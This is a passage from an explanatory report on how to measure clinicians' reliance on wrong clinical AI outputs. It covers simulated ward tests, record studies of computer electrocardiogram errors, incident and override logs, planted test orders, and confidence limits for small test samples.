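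An exploratory analysis found that the AI helped most in the hardest cases and that physicians did slightly worse with it in the easiest ones. The researchers counted a case as hard if physicians often got it wrong without AI. A case could therefore look hard because the unassisted group did badly on it by chance, and results with the AI would then tend to look better by comparison even if the AI had no effect. The researchers recognise this problem and treat the finding as a hypothesis.

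The virtual patients are another source of uncertainty. A check of the transcripts found that the patients had departed from their instructions in 16 of the 260 consultations, although excluding these did not change the main result. *Large Language Model–Powered AI-Assisted Simulated Patient for Nursing Education* (Chan, Hung and colleagues, 2026) also lists invented facts and inconsistent role-playing as persistent problems with virtual patients.

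A virtual patient can also communicate more clearly than a real one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) compared members of the public using a chatbot for medical advice with language models simulating those users. The simulated users did better on average and varied less, and their scores only weakly predicted those of real people. Although these users were seeking advice from a chatbot rather than a doctor, the same problem could arise in a medical consultation. A real patient may forget a medicine, play down chest pain or answer a different question. If virtual patients always answer clearly, both the physician and the AI will look more accurate than they would in a clinic.

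Hospitals often use trained actors as patients. An actor can look frightened or out of breath but costs more and cannot repeat every answer exactly.

### What each study can support

The two main simulations measured different things, so their headline figures are not two estimates of the same rate.

| | Festor and colleagues | Cusacovich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 38 intensive-care doctors | 13 family physicians |
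| Setting | Simulated ward with a mannequin and a nurse | Voice consultations from home |
| Wrong AI outputs | Extreme doses planted by the researchers | The assistant's own mistakes |
| When the advice appeared | After the doctor had chosen a dose | Throughout the consultation |
| Main response to wrong outputs | Would the doctor stop it? | Did the first diagnosis match it? |
| Comparison | Safe recommendations; each doctor's earlier dose | Consultations with hidden suggestions |
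| Best-supported conclusion | Doctors stop most, but not all, gross dosing errors | Many shared errors occur without any AI influence |

Planted errors ensure that every doctor faces a known danger, but the researchers decide how obvious it is. The assistant's own mistakes are realistic by definition, but researchers can't control how many occur or how severe they are. Researchers can combine the two approaches by first finding out how the software fails and then planting those failures.

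*Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (2026) describes a study of software that listened to staff handing over a patient from the operating room to intensive care and wrote a note. Two clinicians first acted out five handovers and classified the errors in the notes, including omissions, additions and wrong statements. In separate sessions, ten pairs of medical students or first-year doctors used the software in simulated handovers. Testers could reproduce an omission from the first stage, such as a missing allergy, in the second to see which participants notice it.

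### Does realism raise or lower automation bias?

Realism could lower measured automation bias because a clinician at a bedside has more ways to discover an error. She can see the patient, hear an alarm or ask someone. She may also take a mannequin more seriously than a paragraph on a screen. But a researcher watching the simulation may make her more careful than she would be on her own unit.

Realism could also make clinicians more likely to accept the software's advice without checking it. On a ward, checking a patient's weight may mean walking to another bed or logging in to another computer while other patients need attention. A colleague may also vouch for the software.

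The published figures cannot settle the question. Doctors in the sepsis simulation let 17% of unsafe recommendations through, while the mostly nurse participants in the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong ones, but the studies also differed in profession, task, size of error and order of decisions. A different pair of studies reverses the comparison. In the consultation simulation, 57% of first diagnoses matched the visible error, while in the image experiment described earlier, wrong advice overturned only 14% of the dermatologists' correct judgements.

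Even a single element of realism, such as time pressure, is hard to reproduce, because a countdown on a screen is different from knowing that a patient is deteriorating next door. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to describe the same pathology experiment as the 2024 study with 28 experts, again reports that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. It suggests that this may be because there were too few cases of the bias to detect a difference, or because of how the researchers created time pressure.

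A direct test would randomly assign nurses to a written case or a simulated ward, with the same heparin cases and planted errors in both formats. If 17% of nurses accepted the wrong rate in one format and 37% in the other, the test would need about 75 nurses per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a difference between 17% and 27%, it would need about 265 per group. Both calculations use only one planted error per nurse. The sepsis study had 38 participants in total.

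If the formats did give different results, the researchers would still need to find out why. They could start with the written case and add one element at a time, first a phone that someone answers, then a patient in a bed, then three other patients. If the phone accounted for most of the difference, a manufacturer could use a written test with a working phone line as a cheap substitute for a full simulation.

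A more realistic simulation would run the scenario on a working ward, using an empty bed, the staff on duty and a training copy of the record system. None of the simulations in this section did this. Testing there would reveal problems that a simulation centre cannot, such as a bed scale that is usually broken or a pharmacy line that nobody answers after midnight. However, staff would have to cancel sessions when the ward became too busy, so most of the results would come from quiet shifts, when nurses have the most time to check.

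## Records and tests from software in clinical use

A scenario would use an invented patient even if it were run on a working ward. To learn how clinicians respond to wrong advice about real patients, researchers have to look for errors the software made by itself and trace what happened next.

### Wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms

The best-known example, the electrocardiogram study cited earlier, predates most clinical AI. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004), Bogun, Anh and colleagues collected 2,298 recordings that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. They reread every recording and, where the computer was wrong, searched the patient's medical records for the consequences.

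In a 2004 study, the computer had wrongly labelled recordings from 382 patients. The physician who ordered the test did not correct the wrong reading for 92 of them (24%), and 39 (10%) received unnecessary treatment. Error rates from 2004 are a poor guide to current products, but other researchers later saw physicians behave the same way with other programs.

Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences*, examined 10,279 hospital recordings and found that physicians had corrected 85% of the computer's false readings. Physicians in primary care corrected a smaller share. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, checked recordings from 988 Swedish primary care patients and found 89 wrong labels. The physician's own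 interpretation was on file for 77 of these, and in 36 of the 77 (47%) the physician had accepted the error. Depending on the 12 undocumented cases, physicians accepted between 40% and 54% of all 89 errors.

Lindow and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hillson and colleagues, who gave primary care physicians simulated cases that included two recordings with a wrong computer reading. This allows a rough comparison between scenarios and practice:

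| Study | Setting | Wrong readings that physicians let stand |
|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital records | 15% |
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital records | 24% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care records | 47% |
| Hillson and colleagues | Simulated primary care cases | 76% and 90% |

Physicians therefore accept wrong computer readings in practice, but apparently less often than in the simulated cases. Two recordings are too few to show much about the size of the gap, and they may have been unusually hard. Physicians in practice can also ask for help. In Sweden they consulted a cardiologist in nine cases, and the cardiologist corrected the reading every time. If the physicians had accepted the reading in those nine cases, the figure would have been about 58%.

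None of the three studies of records had a control arm. In a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues also summarise, hospital residents interpreted recordings that the computer had misread. They were correct 57% of the time without the computer's reading and 48% of the time with it, so most of their mistakes would have happened anyway. Some physicians in the 24% and the 47% probably misread the recording themselves, which makes these figures upper limits on how many the computer misled.

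Bogun and Lindow also started from recordings that the computer had labelled abnormal. Neither study included patients whose arrhythmia the computer missed, so the results cover only commission errors.

Records are better than scenarios at showing what follows a wrong decision. Of the 92 patients whose physicians did not correct the error in the older study, 42% received unnecessary treatment. In Sweden, 12 of 36 patients started anti-clotting drugs they did not need. Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in the records, and five of the 12 later received a correct diagnosis. A scenario that ends with the physician's decision would miss these corrections.

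The Swedish data could also help testers choose realistic errors. Extra heartbeats caused about half of the wrong labels. The computer was wrong in 7% of the cases it labelled as atrial fibrillation and 34% of those it labelled as atrial flutter, a related rhythm. A scenario set for this software should therefore include recordings with extra heartbeats and recordings wrongly labelled as flutter.

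### Why incident reports miss accepted errors

Hospitals and manufacturers send reports of device problems to FDA. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 943 of these reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. The two with the most were a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor for consumers. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports about only 5.2% of the devices it examined.

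The other devices may also have had errors, since people can report only the errors they notice. Suppose a nurse accepts 3,168 units of heparin an hour for the 80 kg patient and he bleeds. Staff may blame the heparin, which can cause bleeding even at the correct dose. If he does not bleed, nobody has a reason to check the weight. A nurse who catches the error may correct it without reporting it. Because both accepted and caught errors can go unreported, an acceptance rate cannot be calculated from the reports.

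Asking clinicians whether AI misled them may not reveal much. In a review of complacency about automation, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 experiment in which nearly half of the errors that clinicians made with AI were associated with its misleading influence. In interviews, the clinicians denied that it had misled them.

Staff may also notice a harm without realising that AI was involved. The Patient Safety Authority (2025) has found very few reports in Pennsylvania's database that name AI as a cause or contributing factor. It warns that reporters may leave out the product's name or not know that a device uses AI. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, many organisations have no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system.

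The reports that do reach FDA often lack basic facts. In Babic and colleagues' sample, none gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. The database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate event rates from it. Some errors do not count as malfunctions. If a model gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, it may still be well calibrated, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. Only results from many patients can show that the model is wrong too often.

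Babic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors and how people applied the devices were particularly likely to cause harm. This is a good reason to test users, but it is weaker evidence about how dangerous user errors are compared with device faults, because people may report a user error mainly when it has hurt someone, while manufacturers must report many faults that hurt nobody.

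ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, runs a separate reporting pathway for AI incidents, according to HIT Consultant. This should make reports about AI easier to find and compare, but someone still has to recognise that something went wrong.

### What acceptance and override logs show

Software can log every recommendation and whether the user accepted or overrode it. Unlike incident reports, these logs include cases in which nobody noticed a problem and show how many times the software was used, but they do not record which recommendations were right.

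Two invented hospitals show why that matters. Each has dosing software that makes 1,000 recommendations, and nurses at each hospital override 3% of them:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 980 | 800 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 24 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 | 6 |
| Total overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 194 |

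Hospital A has good software and attentive nurses. At Hospital B, nurses override right and wrong recommendations equally often, so their review provides almost no protection. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two apart.

A high override rate can mean that the software is poor or that users reject good advice. Likewise, if overrides fall from 10% to 3% over six months, the software may have improved, or nurses may have stopped checking its advice.

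Hospitals can resolve much of this by having experts review a random sample of the recommendations that nurses accepted. The experts should judge each case without seeing the AI output. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about 40 errors at Hospital B and none at Hospital A. Reviewing only the overrides would miss all 194 accepted errors.

In records from clinical use, as in scenario tests, the rate on the pump is more informative than the click, because a nurse who clicks "Override" may change the rate by only a trivial amount. The time between display and click is weak evidence of whether the nurse checked the patient's weight. Two seconds seems too short for a check, but she may have weighed the patient ten minutes earlier.

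Logs are most useful after someone discovers a fault, because they then contain known errors that reached real users. Suppose the manufacturer learns that for three weeks its software misread the weights of patients transferred from one hospital. If the log contains 60 of these errors and nurses set the pump to the wrong rate in 42 cases, the acceptance rate for that error was 70%. The manufacturer could compare this figure with the result of its weight scenario to check directly whether the scenario predicts behaviour on the ward.

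Studies of clinical AI rarely seem to report how often clinicians agree with the AI or override it. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, found no such figures in the studies it included, although some of those studies described human oversight as a safeguard.

### What field studies measure

Other field studies measure whether clinicians follow procedure. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) covers 87 nurses at a Romanian university hospital, where software scores adult inpatients for signs of deterioration and sends alerts to the nursing station. The researchers checked ten of each nurse's responses to alerts against five of the hospital's rules, such as recording that a person had verified the output and reporting implausible outputs.

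Only 44 of the 87 nurses met all five criteria in all ten responses. This standard was strict, since a nurse who met all five criteria 93% of the time would have about a 48% chance of doing so in all ten. Among nurses with training in AI governance, 70% met this standard, compared with 36% of the others. The nurses were not randomly assigned to training, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more comparable.

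The study did not measure reliance on wrong outputs. A nurse's note that she verified an alert is evidence only that she wrote the note. Nurses who document carefully may also check alerts carefully, but the audit cannot show this. The audit also started from alerts the software had sent, so it could not show what happened when a patient deteriorated without one.

Randomised trials in live care can test whether patients do better when clinicians have the software. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers assign whole clinics to use it or not, which prevents clinicians in the comparison group from picking up its advice from colleagues. In a discussion of language models, *From model failure to system harm* mentions one such trial in Kenya and says that most evidence on these models still comes from simulated or non-prospective evaluations.

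A trial that compares error rates in clinics with and without the software does not by itself measure reliance on wrong outputs. If treatment errors fell from 20% to 16% of visits, patients would benefit overall, but the remaining 16% could include errors that the AI had introduced. To find these, reviewers would have to judge a sample of the AI's outputs and compare each wrong one with what the clinician did. The clinics without the software could serve as a control arm, especially if the software ran in the background there, as in the simulated consultations in Madrid.

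### When the software is unavailable

Clinicians who use software every day may lose some of the skill they need to work without it. That loss affects safety when the network fails, and it may also make wrong outputs harder to catch. A nurse who has not calculated a heparin rate for a year may no longer notice that 3,168 units an hour is too much for an 80 kg patient.

Colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel, is a good setting for measuring whether doctors lose skill after using AI, because hospitals can count how often doctors find precancerous growths with or without software that marks them. Researchers could compare doctors' unaided detection rates before and after a period of regular AI use. A lower rate afterwards would suggest a loss of skill, though changes in patients or workload could also explain it. The comparison would not measure whether doctors rely on wrong AI outputs.

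A scenario set should include a case in which the software is down. The nurse sees the message "No recommendation available" and has to calculate the infusion rate herself or ask the pharmacist. Testers would record the rate on the pump, how long the patient waited, and whether the nurse knew the hospital's backup procedure.

Loss of skill could also distort the control arm. Suppose nurses once made errors in 5% of unaided cases, but make them in 12% after a year with the software. If the software lowers their error rate to 8%, a test with current users would show a benefit of 4 percentage points, although patients face more errors than before the hospital bought it. Testing some nurses who have never used the software would reveal the problem, if they have similar experience with heparin.

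### Planted errors in live work

Airport security has a way to test people during real work. The screening system adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to flag it. The system then reveals that the weapon was not real. Screeners know that such tests occur but not when, so they cannot pay closer attention only when they are being tested.

Planting errors in live clinical work seems to be rare, if anyone does it at all. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, nobody has yet tried it with sonographers during a live scan. This is riskier than planting imaginary weapons in security screening, because a clinician who followed a planted overdose could kill a patient. A hospital should therefore never attach false advice to a real patient. It could instead add a fictional patient to a list that clinicians review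 away from the bedside, such as a pharmacist's queue of orders or a radiologist's list of scans.

For the heparin software, a hospital might plant an order in the pharmacist's queue for 3,168 units an hour, written for a fictional man whose record gives his weight as 176 kg in one place and 80 kg in another. If ten pharmacists each reviewed one planted order per shift and worked 20 shifts a month, the hospital would collect 200 responses a month. If each pharmacist also reviewed 200 real orders per shift, about 0.5% of the orders would be planted. A simulation session cannot keep errors this rare and still produce that many results.

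Such a test would need several protections:

- The planted order cannot reach a pump, a dispensing machine or a real patient's record.
- The software reveals the test as soon as the pharmacist approves the order, rejects it or tries to call the ward.
- The hospital suspends testing when the queue is long or the pharmacy is short of staff, because every planted order takes time from real patients.
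- Staff know in advance that tests will occur.
- The hospital follows the same rules on ethical review and the privacy of individual results as in a scenario test.

A pharmacist might still assume that a suspicious order is a test and treat it casually. The hospital would have to watch for slower responses to real errors and stop the tests if it found any. The method also cannot test bedside nurses, because they can see that the patient does not exist.

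### From an incident to a scenario

Incidents can reveal errors that designers would not have thought of. Babic and colleagues describe one involving HeartFlow's software, which estimates from a scan whether narrowed heart arteries restrict blood flow. In January 2019, a patient received a negative result but later had severe chest pain, and a further scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which a thin tube is passed into the heart's arteries.

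HeartFlow blamed the wrong result on an analyst's mistake, not the software. Babic and colleagues therefore object to classifying the event as an injury, a category that implies the device may have been responsible. Whether the analyst or the software was at fault matters for judging the product, but less for testing the decision workflow, because the hospital received a wrong result either way.

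*From model failure to system harm* recommends that reports of AI incidents include the software version, input, output, user's response and subsequent action. The account of this incident gives the output and the outcome, but not whether the first doctor had any reason to doubt the result. The designers have to fill such gaps with the help of cardiologists:

| Part | Known from the incident | Added by the designers |
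|---|---|---|
| Patient | Later had severe chest pain | A 61-year-old man whose chest feels tight when he climbs stairs |
| AI output | Negative and wrong | "0.88: flow not restricted" for a main artery; 0.80 or lower would count as restricted |
| Evidence against the output | Not stated | The scan shows a severe narrowing in that artery |
| Working conditions | Not stated | Eight results to review in the 30 minutes before a clinic |
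| Safe response | Not stated | The cardiologist requests a new analysis or another test |
| Unsafe response | Not stated | The cardiologist rules out a heart problem and ends the investigation |

The panel then has to confirm that cardiologists can see the narrowing and would question the result if they had enough time. If not, their review does not safeguard against this error, and the manufacturer needs another safeguard, such as a second analyst. A matched case would show the same 0.88 with a mild narrowing, where sending the patient for catheterisation would be under-reliance. Participants in the control arm would see both scans without the number.

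The same incident suggests a second scenario. Staff found the error when the patient had severe chest pain, but one case does not show how often other staff would find it. In the scenario, emergency doctors assess a patient with severe chest pain and unclear first tests. Half of them see "0.88: flow not restricted" in the patient's record from three weeks earlier, and the other half see the same record without that entry. If more doctors in the first group send the patient home, this would show that an old AI output can mislead people who never used the software.

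## How much a scenario result can prove

Fifteen nurses working through the heparin weight scenario could all catch the error by luck, even if a fair number of nurses would start the pump at 3,168 units an hour for an 80 kg patient. A perfect result therefore doesn't prove that nurses hardly ever make this mistake.

### When nobody fails

If each nurse accepts the wrong rate with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* nurses accepts it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10% and 15 nurses, that is 0.9^15, or 21%. About one test in five would produce a perfect result even though one nurse in ten would start the overdose.

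Statisticians turn the question around and ask how high *p* could be before a perfect result became unlikely, which usually means a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 15 nurses, 0.05^(1/15) is 0.819, so the limit is 18%. The test is good evidence against a failure rate above 18%, but a rate of 5% or 10% would fit the result quite well. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 nurses without a failure, and getting it below 1% takes 299. Dividing 3 by the number of nurses gives nearly the same limits and is easier to remember.

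A single failure raises the limit considerably. The calculation is the same, except that it uses the chance of seeing at most one failure, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

| Nurses tested | Upper limit if none fails | Upper limit if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 7.8% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 1.6% |

These limits assume that the nurses are a random sample of the people who will use the software and that they respond independently. If all 299 work at one hospital whose pharmacy regularly drills staff on weight errors, the 1% limit applies only to that hospital. Nurses elsewhere could fail far more often, and testing more nurses from the same hospital would not reveal this.

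### Why usability tests use 15 people

FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and manufacturers commonly test about that many. A perfect result from 15 people still leaves a limit of 18%, but the number makes sense for a usability test. The test looks for faults in the design and for the reasons people make mistakes, and one participant can be enough to reveal a fault.

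A scenario test with 15 people will probably expose common faults and miss rare ones. If a fault affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of the 15 encounters it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. That chance is 96% for a fault that affects one user in five, 79% for one in ten and 14% for one in a hundred.

Suppose one of the 15 nurses starts the pump at 3,168 units an hour and explains afterwards that she mistook the 176 on the screen for the patient's height in centimetres. The manufacturer now knows what to change. It would gain little by testing hundreds more nurses to find out whether 2% or 6% make the same mistake, and it probably could not afford to interview them all.

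A larger sample becomes worthwhile when the design cannot remove the error and the manufacturer relies on clinicians to catch it. The safety argument then depends on a catch rate, such as the 90% assumed in the earlier example, and interviews cannot support that figure. Showing with 95% confidence that nurses catch at least 90% of wrong recommendations takes 29 nurses if none of them misses the error, or 46 if one does. A manufacturer could run both kinds of test, watching and interviewing 15 nurses on a simulated ward and giving a larger group the same case in writing. The measured rate would apply to the written case, where nurses may be more or less careful than at a bedside.

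### Several cases from the same clinician

Recruiting clinicians is expensive, so researchers often give each one several cases. Responses from the same person tend to be similar, because a nurse who checks the patient's weight in one case will probably check it in the next. A second response from the same nurse therefore adds less information than a response from a different nurse.

A standard formula estimates how many independent responses a set of repeated ones is worth. For *n* clinicians with *m* cases each, it is

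*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between two responses from the same clinician. If *ρ* is 0, one response gives no clue to the other, and if it is 1, the two always match.

In the sepsis simulation, Festor and colleagues gave 38 doctors two unsafe recommendations each, for a total of 76 responses. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between each doctor's two responses, the 76 responses carry as much information as about 58 independent ones (76 / 1.3). The published confidence interval for the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped, 75% to 91%, is what 76 independent responses would give. With 58, it widens to about 73% to 93%, so doctors might let through 7% to 27% of unsafe recommendations. The researchers could replace the assumed correlation with an estimate by counting how many doctors stopped both unsafe recommendations, one or neither.

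The correction is small when each nurse sees two cases but grows quickly as cases are added. If 15 nurses each saw 20 planted errors, a manufacturer might report 300 responses without a failure and claim a limit of 1%. At a correlation of 0.3, those responses are equivalent to only about 45 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 6%. With 15 nurses, adding more cases could never raise that equivalent above 15 / 0.3, or 50 independent responses. Giving each nurse several cases is still a good way to compare types of error, because each nurse serves as their own control.

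### From the test to the ward

To predict how many wrong decisions will occur in use, a hospital can apply the formula from the earlier comparison of two heparin products. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *a* the acceptance rate of wrong outputs and *r* the rate at which clinicians replace correct advice with a wrong decision, the final error rate is

*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

Suppose the AI gives an unsafe recommendation 2% of the time and clinicians let through 17% of these, as the doctors in the sepsis simulation did. The first part of the formula is then 0.02 × 0.17 = 0.0034, or 3.4 unsafe recommendations per 1,000. A hospital that used the software 50 times a day would let through about 62 a year. With the wider interval of 7% to 27%, the rate could be from 1.4 to 5.4 per 1,000, even if the 2% were known exactly.

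The second part can easily be larger because most of the advice is correct. If clinicians replace 1% of correct recommendations with a wrong decision, that adds 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, or 9.8 wrong decisions per 1,000. The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped in the simulation cannot be used as *r*, because some of those doctors may have preferred another safe dose. The two parts may also differ in severity. An extreme overdose of noradrenaline could kill a patient, while a wrong decision after correct advice might be a slightly low dose.

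The acceptance rate also varies with the type of error. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers corrected the AI's false alarms in 29 of 46 cases involving large benign calcium deposits (63%), but in only 9 of 42 involving benign masses (21%). In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality. This result warrants caution because some readers would probably have missed those abnormalities unaided, and because the published percentages for false alarms in the same analysis add up to more than 100%.

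With an acceptance rate of 70%, the same 2% error rate would let through 14 wrong outputs per 1,000 instead of 3.4. A manufacturer should therefore calculate *e* × *a* separately for each type of error and add the results. Suppose the heparin software makes 20 errors per 1,000 recommendations. Five are gross overdoses, which nurses accept 17% of the time, and 15 are subtler errors, which they accept 60% of the time. About 10 errors then get through. A test that included only the gross overdoses would have predicted 3.4, because it would have applied the 17% acceptance rate to all 20 errors.

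### When errors are rare

In the sepsis simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. At an error rate of 2%, a doctor would see one unsafe recommendation in 50. Visual search researchers have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *The message matters* cites a long series of laboratory experiments that found this effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 specialist radiologists at a US hospital. They added the images slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in one laboratory session, where the share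 of cancers was 50%.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had overlooked in the clinic. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no phone calls or waiting patients to distract them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but other explanations remain possible. They also cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues, in which rarity did not change how well radiologists could tell cancers from healthy images overall. The two findings are compatible if rarity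 makes people demand stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. Radiologists would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms without becoming worse at telling the two kinds of image apart.

If clinicians treat AI errors the same way, a test with many wrong outputs will underestimate *a* and overestimate *r*. After a month without a wrong heparin rate, a nurse may assume there is a good reason for an odd one. Purely as an illustration, the ratio from the mammography study (30% to 12%, or 2.5 times) would raise the 17% to about 43%, and 8.5 unsafe recommendations per 1,000 would get through instead of 3.4.

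That step needs its own evidence because a rare cancer is not the same as a rare AI error. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if AI seldom errs. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an earlier experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than people working without automation did.

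A more recent experiment gave mixed results. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people, mostly students, to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions, with a computer aid recommending one. The aid was reliable on 90% of missions for some participants and on 65% for others. All participants got feedback after every decision.

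Overall, the aid's reliability did not significantly affect how often participants rejected its wrong advice. Participants whose display gave more detail about the aid's calculations rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one. This is weak evidence, because a test of whether the effect of reliability depended on the display was not significant. The participants were also novices, and an aid that fails on one mission in ten is still much less reliable than one that is wrong 2% of the time.

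Medical records do not clearly support the concern either. In the electrocardiogram studies, physicians left fewer wrong computer readings uncorrected in practice than in simulated cases. Other differences, such as having a cardiologist to consult, may have outweighed any effect of rarity. The figure of 3.4 per 1,000 may therefore be too low, but nobody can yet calculate a reliable correction.

Manufacturers could measure the effect directly for their own software. They would give each nurse one planted error at the end of a session, after 2, 9 or 49 correct recommendations, which makes the error rates about 33%, 10% and 2%. If acceptance of the planted error rose steadily from the first group to the third, the third result would be the best basis for a prediction. The third group would also be more tired, so manufacturers could add a group that did 49 other tasks before seeing the same three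 recommendations as the first group.

Another option is Evans and colleagues' method, which resembles the planted orders suggested earlier for a pharmacist's queue. The researchers invented names and identification numbers for the test patients and blocked the images from official reporting. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but they learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. None reported recognising a test case. However, the researchers planted cancers rather than AI errors.

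Rarity also weakens the argument that a second person will catch what the first one misses. If a nurse and a pharmacist each accept 17% of wrong rates independently, both accept 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that people who see events equally rarely in a similar setting can develop the same bias, which makes their errors correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two checks, both accept 0.17² + 0.3 × 0.17 × 0.83, or 7.1%. The second check still helps, but it misses more than twice as many errors as it would if the checks were independent.

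### How accurate the AI would have to be

The same reasoning can also start from a tolerable error rate and give the accuracy the AI needs. Tajima did this for nursing with a model in which the final error rate is the nurse's reliance on the AI multiplied by the AI's error rate. Reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task and falls with the nurse's experience.

For a new nurse on a complex task, Tajima's coefficients reduce to

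reliance = 0.671 + 0.301 × accuracy

For new nurses on complex tasks, reliance is 94% when the AI is 89.4% accurate. Multiplying this reliance by the AI's 10.6% error rate gives a final error rate of 10%. These nurses therefore need an AI that is right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10%, and at least 78% of the time to keep them below 20%. For experienced nurses on simple tasks, the required accuracies are 81% and 54%.

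Tajima gives a narrow confidence interval for the first threshold, 88% to 90%, but it reflects only uncertainty in fitting the model to speed-dating data from lay people, not the possibility that nurses behave differently. Tajima also chose the effects of experience and difficulty on theoretical grounds instead of estimating them.

A larger problem for a safety argument is that the model uses one reliance figure for good and bad advice, so it assumes that the new nurse accepts 94% of wrong recommendations. Ignoring *r*, the AI's error rate can be at most the tolerable error rate divided by *a*, so the required accuracy depends heavily on that assumption:

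| Source of the acceptance rate | Wrong recommendations accepted | Accuracy needed to keep errors below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tajima's model, new nurse and complex task | 94% | 89% |
| Choudhury and colleagues, written cases | 50% | 80% |
| Festor and colleagues, simulated ward | 17% | 41% |

The last row would make no sense as advice to a hospital, since software that is wrong more often than right would waste most of a clinician's time, but it shows why *a* is worth measuring. Tajima found much the same after adding the ability to catch errors to the model. If new nurses overturned half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed, the accuracy needed to keep errors on complex tasks below 20% fell from 78% to 52%.

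Tajima also examined cases where nurses override correct advice and get the answer wrong. In the model, experienced nurses on simple tasks follow even a perfect AI only 57% of the time. If their own judgement is right 80% of the time, they make errors in 0.43 × 0.20, or 8.6%, of all decisions. If it is right only 70% of the time, they make errors in about 13%, so no improvement in the AI can bring errors below 10%. This is the *r* in the earlier formula. A manufacturer that responds to a poor test result by improving only the model may therefore be addressing the smaller part of the problem.

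### Language models in place of clinicians

Testing 299 nurses takes months, whereas a language model told to act as a nurse can work through the weight scenario thousands of times in a day. Software developers already use such simulated users to test chatbots and other AI systems. Researchers can find out whether results from simulated users predict what people do by running the same test with both.

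Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared several language models with people deciding whether to rely on an AI. In the human study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a question and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI sounded confident, moderately sure or doubtful. Wang and Hu gave the printed questions to the models.

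People relied on confident answers about college mathematics 90% of the time and on answers that expressed doubt 15% of the time. For one model, Phi 3.5, the rates were 95% and 83%, so doubt made little difference. For a version of Qwen, they were 5% and 0%. Even the most accurate model's rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points across the 15 combinations of subject and wording. That model also predicted the differences between subjects less accurately than a rule that assumed there were none.

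An error of 22.5 points would make the heparin result useless. If 17% of nurses accepted the overdose, a model standing in for them with an error of that size might give a figure of 0% or 40%. Wang and Hu had to guess which wording went with which question in the original study, and the models they tested date from 2024. Newer models may do better, but a manufacturer that wants to use one would have to repeat the comparison with nurses.

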